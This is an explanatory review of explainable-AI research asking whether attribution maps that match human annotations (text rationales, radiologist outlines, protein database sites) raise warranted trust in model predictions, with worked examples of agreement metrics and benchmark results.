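# Attributions that match human annotations, and whether the match raises trust in model predictions

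## Attributions, annotations, agreement and trust

An attribution method scores how much each part of a machine learning model's input, such as the words of a sentence, the pixels of an image or the amino acids of a protein, contributed to the model's prediction. Researchers developed these methods because modern neural networks compute their predictions from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for a prediction by looking directly at those numbers. Attribution is part of explainable AI, a field that aims to make model predictions understandable to the people who build or use the models.

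People can also annotate an input by marking part of it. A reader might underline the phrase that makes a film review positive, and a radiologist might outline a tumour on a scan. Researchers often compare attributions with annotations of the same inputs, and many expect a close match to make people trust the prediction. Whether it does depends on what the attribution scores and the annotations mean, how researchers measure the match, and what they count as trust, all of which vary across the literature.

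### What an attribution is

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) treat a model as a function $F$ that turns an input $x$ with $n$ parts into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a label. They compare $x$ with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information (for images, usually a black picture). They define an attribution as a list of $n$ numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of part $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$ relative to the baseline. The definition needs a baseline because assigning credit to a cause always involves a comparison with the case where the cause is missing.

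One text model classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. Given "how many townships have a population above 50?", it predicts a numeric answer, and the attributions credit the words "how many", much as a person would expect. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" was a trigger for the prediction "yes/no", though a human annotator would not have marked it.

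Sundararajan and colleagues computed scores for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from a photograph of the retina. The scores concentrated on a few pixels that seem to be lesions, with positive scores around the edges of each lesion and negative scores inside. Such scores form a saliency map when displayed as colours over the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues also marked the lesions visible to a person on the same photograph and confirmed that the scores fell on them. They suggested that retina specialists might use the scores to build trust in the network's predictions. Both the comparison and the claim about trust therefore appear, informally, in one of the founding papers of the field.

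### Integrated gradients

The method in that paper is integrated gradients. It starts with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. The gradient alone makes a poor attribution because a model's output can level off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the whole output.

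Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients along the way. It draws a straight line from the baseline to the input, takes the gradient at every point on the line, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the distance that the part has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is ½. The distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is correct. This illustrates a general property called completeness, which means that the scores of all parts add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If a network gives a probability of 0.02 for the black picture and 0.92 for the photograph, the pixel scores sum to 0.90.

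In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness gives the correct total, so users can check the sum and add points if it is off.

The resulting scores are still not the only reasonable ones. Suppose the model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number. A method from economics gives each number half, by averaging over the orders in which the two could be changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective". Since two reasonable methods can disagree about a function this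 simple, an annotation may match one method's scores but not the other's, even for the same model.

### Grad-CAM

For images, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced a different method, *Grad-CAM*, which applies to convolutional networks. These networks pass many small filters over an image, layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to things like object parts and the grid still preserves their position.

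The computation has two steps. For a class $c$, say "dog", with score $y^c$, the method first works out how much each feature map $A^k$ matters, by averaging the gradient of the score over all $Z$ cells of the map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets every negative result to zero, the operation written ReLU:

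$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values from their maps because the regions with those values probably belong to other objects. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

The map's drawback is its low resolution. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has only 14 by 14 cells, and software enlarges it to the size of the picture. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a patch of 16 by 16. The map can show where the cat is, but not whether its stripes or ears led the network to predict "tiger cat" rather than some other cat. To show that detail, they multiply the map by a finer gradient-based one.

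### What people mark

An annotation records which parts of an input the annotator judged to matter for the correct label, and it contains no information about any model.

In text, the words that annotators mark form a rationale. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven datasets with rationales into one benchmark, ranging from pairs of short sentences to full reports of clinical trials that average 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words). They distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence to support the label, from comprehensive ones, which contain all of it. If a critic praises a film six times and the annotator stops after marking two passages, an attribution that highlights the other four will be scored as wrong. DeYoung and colleagues therefore gathered comprehensive rationales for part of the test data.

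Instructions also affect which words annotators highlight. In one of the seven datasets, annotators had to highlight words in both sentences when the sentences contradicted each other, but could highlight words only in the second when the two were unrelated. Annotators also differ from one another. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with a majority vote or with existing rationales, and found that average overlap on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for fact-checking. It therefore makes little sense to expect a model to match one set of human annotations perfectly.

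People annotate images by drawing boxes around objects or tracing their outlines. A box is quick to draw but includes some background at its corners, while an outline follows the object. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes two public datasets that recur in this literature, PASCAL VOC, with 20 object classes, and COCO, with 80. Both kinds of annotation show where the object is, but useful evidence may also lie elsewhere in the image. Sundararajan and colleagues point to a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf under the insect also received credit.

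Eye tracking can record which words people look at without anyone having to mark them. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, used webcams to record people reading a passage to answer a question, with 126 readers in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. For each word, they divided the total time a reader spent looking at it by that reader's total for the passage, then averaged over readers. Gaze is an attractive alternative because rationales are expensive and carry biases from annotation guidelines and annotators' backgrounds. But gaze and rationales are far from interchangeable. On a scale where 50% is chance, reading time separated the words of the marked answer from the rest with a score of about 60% for English and Spanish and about 70% for German. Readers also spent longer on passages when they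 went on to answer wrongly, so reading time probably reflects difficulty as well as relevance.

For proteins, the annotations come from databases. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the UniProt database lists which positions in the chain bind other molecules, carry out a chemical reaction (the active site) or sit inside a cell membrane. *Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction* (Wenzel, Grüner and Strodthoff, 2023) gives the example of the enzyme catalase-3, which has active sites at positions 65 and 138. According to *UniProt and Mass Spectrometry-Based Proteomics*, such entries may come from experts who interpret published experiments, from large-scale experiments or from computational predictions. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* explains that the experts are generally biologists or biochemists at PhD level, who read the publications in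 full and reconcile conflicting results. They cannot review every entry. *Annotation of biologically relevant ligands in UniProtKB using ChEBI* counts around 568,000 reviewed entries in October 2022, against more than 229 million that automatic systems had annotated. When an entry rests on an experiment, an attribution that matches it agrees with a chemical finding rather than with a person's reading, which is what a rationale records.

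### Measuring the match

The most common measures compare two sets. Call the set of parts that people marked $H$. Apply a cut-off to the attribution, for example by keeping the five highest scores, and call the parts that remain $A$. With $|\cdot|$ for the number of parts in a set:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|H|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

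$$\text{intersection over union} = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A \cup H|} \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap H|}{|A| + |H|}$$

Precision is the share of highlighted parts that people also marked, and recall is the share of marked parts that the highlights cover. F1 combines the two. The Dice coefficient, common in medical imaging, equals F1 when both are computed on the same two sets. Intersection over union is lower than F1 whenever the overlap is partial, so scores on the two measures can't be compared directly.

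For example, annotators might mark "truly moving ending" in the ten-word review "The film has a truly moving ending despite its length". An attribution method might give "moving" a score of 0.40, "ending" 0.20, "despite" 0.15, "truly" 0.10, "its" 0.05 and the remaining five words 0.02 each. The three highest-scoring words include two of the marked ones, and the top five include all three.

| Words kept | Precision | Recall | F1 (= Dice) | Intersection over union |
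|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Only the cut-off differs between rows, yet F1 ranges from 0.50 to 0.86 with the same model, scores and annotation. DeYoung and colleagues count a highlighted span as a match when its intersection over union with a marked span exceeds 0.5. Under that rule, the top five words count as a match but the top three don't.

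Researchers choose cut-offs in different ways. To draw a box from a Grad-CAM map, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the highest value and boxed the largest connected piece. The same rule would keep four words of the review. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) tuned the cut-off separately for each attribution method on spare data. The best value ranged from zero to five times the map's average, so a single cut-off for all methods would have favoured some of them.

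Other measures don't require choosing a single cut-off. The precision-recall curve shows precision and recall as the cut-off is lowered, and the area under it is often calculated by averaging the precision at each marked word. In the review, the marked words rank first, second and fourth, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or 0.92. On long inputs a random ordering scores roughly the share of parts that people marked, so 0.3 is poor if annotators marked a third of the text but impressive if they marked a hundredth. Brandl and colleagues used a related measure, the area under the ROC curve, for their gaze data. It equals the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. In the review this is true of 20 of the 21 pairs, which gives 0.95. A random ordering scores 0.5 whatever the share of marked words.

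Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game for images. It looks only at the single highest point of the map. If that point lies on a marked object of the right class, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

They calculated this for each class and averaged over classes, allowing a margin of 15 pixels around each object to avoid unduly penalising coarse maps. The game needs a baseline because objects tend to sit in the middle of photographs. Always pointing at the centre of the image, which requires no model, scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC and 27.7% on COCO.

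One point decides the result of the pointing game, so a map can win while covering a small fraction of the object. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their own method, and which one agreed better with people depended on the task. The version that suppresses evidence shared with other classes was better at pointing on PASCAL VOC with one network design, scoring 85.1% against 79.3% for the plain version. It was worse at boxing the main object in ImageNet pictures, where it missed 57.0% of the time and the plain version missed 38.7%.

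The last measure is correlation. Wenzel and colleagues give each amino acid a 1 if the database marks it and a 0 otherwise, and calculate the ordinary Pearson correlation between these labels and the scores. With labels of this kind the formula reduces to

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s} \sqrt{p\,(1 - p)}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average scores of marked and unmarked parts, $s$ is the standard deviation of all scores and $p$ is the share of marked parts. The review comes out at 0.75. Wenzel and colleagues then test whether the correlations across many proteins lie above zero more consistently than chance would allow. A significant result of that test establishes a dependable match, which may still be a weak one.

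A paper could therefore report 0.50, 0.86 or 0.95 for the same ten scores without any error of arithmetic.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

All of these numbers compare an attribution with human annotations, and computing them doesn't involve running the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that papers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. Annotation agreement measures plausibility, but an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

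To test faithfulness one has to intervene on the input. DeYoung and colleagues propose two simple quantities. Write $m(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text, $m(x \setminus A)$ for the probability after deleting the highlighted words and $m(A)$ for the probability when the model gets only those words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus A) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(A)$$

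If a set of highlights is faithful, removing the highlighted parts of the input should greatly reduce the model's confidence in its prediction, and keeping only those parts should barely reduce it. Neither measure uses human annotations.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that when a saliency map looks odd, the viewer cannot tell whether the model or the attribution method went wrong. Agreement measures are still the standard way to assess plausibility. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists intersection over union, precision, recall, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve as the common choices for language models, and adds that comparisons with human rationales usually overlook faithfulness.

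Agreement with human annotations is a stand-in for plausibility, or how convincing people find the highlights, and the two can differ. A viewer may find a rough blob over a tumour convincing even though it overlaps badly with the annotated outline, or may object to one stray highlight that hardly affects the score. Only experiments with people can show how much more convincing highlights become when F1 rises.

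### What counts as trust

Studies of trust measure at least three things. Self-reported trust is what people state on a rating scale or questionnaire. Reliance is how often people follow the model's predictions. Perceived accuracy is how often people think the model is right. Someone may believe that a model is right nine times out of ten and rate it as fairly trustworthy, but still refuse to follow it on a biopsy decision because a mistake could be fatal.

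Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that mixing up attitude and behaviour may explain why research on explanations and trust has produced inconsistent results. They contrast two studies. Lai and Tan asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews, defined trust as the percentage of machine predictions that participants followed, and reported an increase with heatmaps. Cheng and colleagues showed people explanations of an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a questionnaire, and reported no effect. The findings do not contradict each other, because the first study measured behaviour and the second measured attitude, though both called it "trust". Attitude influences behaviour, but so do workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task.

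Counting followed predictions has a weakness of its own, because people often agree with a model when they would have given the same answer anyway. One remedy is to ask for an answer before and after the model's advice. For numerical estimates this yields the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

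If a person first values a house at 200,000, sees a model's estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000, their weight of advice is 0.5.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that trust exists only where a person stands to lose something if the model is wrong, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust. Among the seven ERASER datasets, they found only two or three with tasks that take a person real effort and where errors have real consequences. This makes it hard to test whether agreement raises trust, because much of the text data that allows a precise measurement of agreement comes from tasks that, by this standard, involve hardly any trust.

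### Warranted trust

More trust is an improvement only if the model merits it. People can over-rely on a model by following its wrong predictions, or lose its benefit by ignoring correct ones, so a natural goal is for trust to match the model's performance. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) find several versions of this goal in the literature under the names "appropriate" and "calibrated" trust.

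Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues set a stronger requirement: trust is warranted when the model's actual trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model would change the trust. In their example of unwarranted trust, a company with a large budget may build both a good model and a polished interface, and users may trust the model because of the interface. Their trust happens to fit the model, but it would not change if somebody swapped in a worse one. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise states that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

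The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Suppose people correctly believe that a model is right 90% of the time. Researchers then degrade its accuracy to 60%, but the highlights still fall on sensible words. If people still believe the model is right 90% of the time, the highlights were keeping trust high regardless of accuracy, as the handsome display did.

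Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues also describe how an explanation could produce warranted trust. A person must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must fit the person's prior idea of good reasoning. The explanation therefore has to be faithful and the reasoning it reveals has to be plausible, but agreement with human annotations is relevant only to plausibility.

### The claim in three links

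Visser and colleagues call the common expectation that explanations raise trust the "explainability-trust hypothesis", a term they take from earlier work by Kästner and others. The hypothesis is appealing for attributions that match human annotations. As Mucsányi and colleagues remark, if a computer diagnosed stomach cancer, most people would want to see the cancer pointed out on the scan before they accepted treatment. An attribution that highlights the place where a doctor would point seems to meet that wish.

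The claim has three links, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- The attribution matches the annotation. This is a matter of measurement, subject to the choice of attribution method, annotation, cut-off and score.
- The match raises trust. Only studies with people can show this, ideally studies that vary the match and keep the predictions the same, and the answer may differ between self-reported trust, reliance and perceived accuracy.
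- The trust is deserved. This requires that trust follow the model's real reliability, and in particular that it fall when the model is wrong.

An attribution can match a human annotation without raising trust, or raise trust in a prediction that is wrong. A saliency map may coincide with a radiologist's outline of a lesion but leave the viewer's trust unchanged, because the viewer could already see the lesion. The map may also raise the viewer's trust when the model has located a malignant lesion correctly but classified it as benign, so that the viewer accepts the wrong diagnosis and the patient goes untreated.

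## Benchmark measurements of how closely attributions match annotations

To test whether attributions match annotations, researchers can run a model on inputs that people have already annotated, compute the attributions and score the overlap. This doesn't require any users. Scores vary widely between proteins, medical images and text, and some are low because the annotators disagree with each other.

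### Proteins

Databases list the functions of different stretches of a protein, so a biologist can say in advance which stretches a good model should rely on. For example, a protein that sits in a cell membrane has transmembrane regions, the stretches that pass through the membrane. If a model predicts "membrane", its attributions should concentrate in those regions.

Wenzel and colleagues tested such expectations on ProtBert, a transformer with 420 million parameters that other researchers had trained on more than two billion protein sequences. They trained it further on two tasks. One was to predict labels from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do and where in the cell they are. The other was to sort enzymes into six classes by the type of reaction they speed up, which the model did with 99.0% accuracy.

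A transformer has a series of layers, each containing several attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the chain. ProtBert has 30 layers of 16 heads, or 480 heads. Ordinary integrated gradients gives each amino acid a single score for the whole model. To get a separate score for each head, Wenzel and colleagues kept the usual straight line from baseline to protein at the input and passed every point on it through the network to the layer they were studying. They computed the attributions there, on the output of the heads, before the layer adds back a copy of its own input. This output has 1,024 numbers per amino acid, 64 from each head, so a head's score for an amino acid is the sum of its 64 attributions.

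Write $R_{t,h}$ for the score of amino acid $t$ in head $h$, and $a_t$ for that amino acid's label, 1 or 0, from the database. For every protein and every head, they calculated two quantities:

$$r_h = \operatorname{corr}_t\,(R_{t,h},\, a_t) \qquad\qquad S_h = \sum_t R_{t,h}$$

The correlation $r_h$ measures whether the head's scores are higher at the annotated positions, and the sum $S_h$ measures whether the head as a whole supports the prediction. Both measures are needed because a head with scores of −0.1 at the active site and −0.5 everywhere else would correlate well with the annotation but count against the predicted class. Wenzel and colleagues tested across proteins whether each quantity was reliably above zero, and identified the heads that passed both tests. They corrected for the number of tests because, with 480 heads, a 5% threshold would let through about 24 by chance.

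| Prediction | Annotations that matched at the input | Annotations that matched in some heads |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Transmembrane regions | Transmembrane regions |
| Catalytic activity | None | Active sites, transmembrane regions, known sequence patterns |
| Binding | None | Transmembrane regions, known sequence patterns |
| Enzyme class | Active sites and binding sites (five of six classes), short motifs (three), transmembrane regions (two) | All four kinds, except transmembrane regions in three classes and motifs in two |

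Several heads matched transmembrane regions, as a biologist would hope, but oddly, none matched the binding sites. The Gene Ontology test data contained fewer annotated proteins than the enzyme data, so some real matches may have gone undetected.

The strength of the matches is hard to judge because Wenzel and colleagues report p-values but not the sizes of the correlations. For some enzyme classes they had several hundred annotated proteins, enough to make a tiny correlation statistically significant. If the correlations for 400 proteins averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.01 and the average would be three standard errors above zero. But a correlation of 0.03 is too weak to see in the saliency map of a single protein.

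They also ran two checks on the attributions. When they shuffled the model's parameters within each layer, fewer heads passed the tests for "membrane", and most were different from the original ones. The intersection over union with the original set was 0.036, compared with 0.43 for a version of ProtBert without the further training. In the second check, they replaced amino acids with alanine, which is small and fairly neutral. Replacing the 64 highest-scoring amino acids in each enzyme lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 86.8%, whereas replacing 64 random ones lowered it to 93.0%, so the scores do pick out amino acids that matter to the model's predictions.

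The attributions for "membrane" also correlated with water-repelling amino acids, which are common inside membranes. The model may match the annotation only because it responds to this chemical property, without recognising transmembrane regions as such.

Wenzel and colleagues suggest using the method to validate models and discover sequence patterns that biologists have missed. They don't claim that a match raises trust, and no biologist used the attributions in the study.

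### Chest X-rays

Unlike the protein study, a benchmark on chest X-rays includes a human score for comparison. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a pacemaker, on 668 test images, and their outlines served as the annotations. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, which showed how well a human expert matches the annotations.

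"Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation" (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, with regions that radiologists had marked on X-rays. It measured how much each attribution overlapped the marked region (intersection over union) and how often the attribution's highest point fell inside it (hit rate, a version of the pointing game). Grad-CAM did best overall, but on average its overlap was 24% lower than that of a separate group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM scored 76% lower.

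Small and irregularly shaped findings had the worst scores, likely in part because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across, which is far too coarse to trace a thin tube. Tubes, pacemakers and other devices were among the findings the network detected most reliably, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969. But Grad-CAM's overlap with the outlines of these devices was only 0.163, and its highest point fell on a device 36% of the time.

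For two findings, Grad-CAM overlapped with the annotations more than the radiologists did. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was more than double theirs, probably because the edges of a consolidation are hard to locate. The two groups of radiologists agreed best on the enlarged heart, and even there their overlap was only 0.72.

These comparisons include only X-rays that showed the finding and for which the model's output produced a map to score, so that classification errors would not count against the attribution method. They therefore exclude false alarms, where trusting the model would do the most harm. A separate analysis of the full test set found that overlap rose with the model's confidence, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.285.

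The researchers noted that advocates of saliency maps hope the maps will encourage clinicians to trust model predictions, and they warned that misplaced highlights could erode trust in correct predictions. They tested neither idea. The radiologists in the study drew outlines and marked points, but the researchers did not ask them to rate or use a prediction.

### Text

DeYoung and colleagues scored three attribution methods on all seven ERASER datasets. The first uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text. The second uses the plain gradient. The third, LIME, repeatedly deletes random words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, with random scores as a baseline.

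| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| Fact-checking | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |
| Yes/no questions | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Clinical trials | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

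On the first five datasets, the best method beats random scores by between 0.01 and 0.16. The highest result in the table, 0.606 on common-sense questions, is only 0.012 above the result for random scores. Accurate predictions don't guarantee good agreement with annotations. The film-review model had an F1 of 0.97 at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but none of its attributions scored above 0.42.

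Attention's high scores on the last two datasets may be an artefact. If a method gives every word the same score, the precision-recall curve has only two points, and the area under a straight line between them is (1 + p) / 2, where p is the share of marked words. For the clinical trials this would be (1 + 0.014) / 2, or 0.507, almost exactly what attention scored. Deleting the words with the most attention also left that model's predictions practically unchanged.

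No attribution method matches human annotations best on every dataset. Attention matches them best on film reviews and reading comprehension, while LIME does best on fact-checking and sentence pairs. DeYoung and colleagues also measured faithfulness, or how much the prediction depended on the highlighted words. LIME did best on all of the first five datasets by that measure, so rankings by agreement and faithfulness can differ. They did not show the highlights to users and make no claim about trust.

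Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, reused the ERASER film reviews and their rationales, turning the reviews into graphs to score attribution methods for graph neural networks. They object to calling agreement with annotations "explanation accuracy", since agreement does not establish faithfulness. They consider trials with people the ideal way to evaluate explanations, and present their benchmark as a fast check to run beforehand.

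*HateXplain* (2020) collected rationales for labels of hate speech, which people disagree about more than they do about film reviews. According to *MFTCXplain* (2025), the dataset contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that supported their choice.

### Large language models

The models behind the ERASER scores are small and old by current standards. The strongest used BERT, a language model from 2018, and each chose from a short list of labels. Annotators can mark the evidence for a label fairly easily, but marking it for every sentence of a long, free-form answer is much harder.

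*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues that open-ended text has no gold-standard attributions, and that human annotations for simpler tasks often reflect how people think more than how the model works. Its evaluation therefore uses other large language models as judges. The attribution method picks the sentences of the prompt that mattered most to an answer from GPT-4o-mini, and the score depends on whether the judges pick the same ones. The match was good on free-form answers and more moderate on biographies that the model wrote from structured data. The sentences that the method and the judges agree on may not be the ones a person would choose.

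In *Learning to Explain* (2026), a language model wrote the rationales for two text datasets, and people checked only a sample of them. For the newest models, agreement with annotations may therefore mean agreement with another model's rationales.

Explanations are also changing form. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that explanation methods for GPT-type models often rely on prompting, such as asking the model to write out its reasoning. The usual overlap measures compare highlights on the input, so they don't apply directly to written reasoning.

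### Disagreement among annotators

How far annotators disagree, and so how high an attribution method can score, differs between tasks. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) gives values for two hate-speech datasets. For HateXplain, with three annotators per post, alpha is 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales. For a Portuguese dataset of comments about Brazilian politicians, where two experts only had to decide whether a comment was offensive, alpha is 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the rationales.

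*Learning to Explain* reports 0.84 for sentences from film reviews and 0.64 for judgements about grammar. Opinions about films tend to depend on obvious words such as "excellent" or "terrible", which helps explain the high figure. But in both datasets, a machine wrote the rationales and people checked them. Two people who check the same proposed rationale will probably agree more often than two people who each start from an unmarked text, so these values aren't comparable with those for HateXplain.

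The labels can be wrong too, and a rationale for a wrong label is a poor standard for judging attributions. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a model appeared to misclassify 597 of 1,922 HateXplain posts. Two researchers with experience in hate-speech detection reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the cases problematic. Some posts labeled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labeled "hate speech" had no clear target. The reviewers saw only posts where the model and the label disagreed, so the rate of problematic cases in the whole dataset is probably much lower.

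The chest X-ray benchmark scores a second group of experts on the same scale as the attribution methods, which is a sensible way to handle disagreement among experts. An overlap of 0.5 can be poor or excellent, depending on whether radiologists reach 0.7 or 0.3 with one another.

### Whether rationales are enough for a model

Even annotators who agree with one another may leave out words that a model needs. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) gave models only the human rationales and checked whether the predictions stayed the same, whereas the usual test scores a model's highlights against those rationales.

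They used six datasets, four of them from ERASER, and four types of model. Their measure reverses ERASER's sufficiency, so that a high value is good, and applies it to the human rationale $H$:

$$\text{Suff}(H) = 1 - \max\big(0,\; m(x) - m(H)\big)$$

The measure has a flaw, which Carton and colleagues noticed in a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia. Annotators highlight nothing in a harmless comment, and the model predicts "no attack" when it receives no text at all. In one example, the empty rationale therefore had a sufficiency of 0.971. To correct for this, they measured how far a rationale improves on an empty input $\varnothing$:

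$$\text{NormSuff}(H) = \frac{\text{Suff}(H) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.95 on the full text, 0.92 on the rationale and 0.90 on an empty input. The rationale's plain sufficiency is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, but the empty input already scores 0.95. The normalised sufficiency is therefore (0.97 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95), or 0.4, meaning the rationale recovers 40% of the probability that the full text adds over an empty input.

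Human rationales were often insufficient, and their sufficiency did not consistently rise with model accuracy. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, was the most accurate model in the study, but on five of the six datasets the rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests.

Individual cases show several reasons why human rationales score poorly. In one, the task was to check a claim about the release year of the album *No Way Out* against a text, but the annotator's rationale left out the album's title, and sufficiency fell to 0.005. In a comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, so removing the marked words barely changed the prediction. In a third case, the annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which are enough for a person to see that two sentences contradict each other, but the model had not learned the contrast.

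Carton and colleagues also measured the accuracy of models trained on full texts and models trained only on rationales. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these models was more accurate on rationales than the full-text model was on full texts, presumably because the rationales left out distracting material. They judged the rationales strong for fact-checking, reading comprehension and full film reviews, mixed for sentence pairs, and poor for short review snippets and personal attacks.

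In a last experiment, they deleted words from the rationales at random. Predictions held up well for film reviews, review snippets and personal attacks, which suggests that these rationales contain much redundant evidence. Such redundancy can lower agreement scores. If an annotator marks six negative phrases in a review and the model relies on only two of them, an attribution that correctly highlights those two has a recall of one third.

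Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. When rationales are insufficient for the model, a faithful attribution has to highlight words that people did not mark, which lowers its agreement score. They studied the quality of rationales, but made no claim about trust and ran no test on users.

### Agreement and people's ratings

Higher agreement should make highlights more convincing, and one benchmark can be used to check this directly. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) collected annotations from ten people for each of 1,100 images and 400 texts. They merged each set of ten annotations into one map, in which parts selected by more people have higher values. For animals, annotators tended to select the face, whereas a traced outline gives every part of the body the same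 weight.

The experiments covered 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Mohseni and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps and scored each one by its average pixel-by-pixel difference from the annotations, which needs no cut-off. They then asked 200 people recruited online to look at the maps and rate from 1 to 10 how well the AI was explaining the object in the image.

The ratings correlated with agreement at 0.428 when the annotations were the graded maps and at 0.268 when they were plain outlines. Agreement therefore predicts what people find convincing, but it accounts for only about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings, respectively (the squared correlations).

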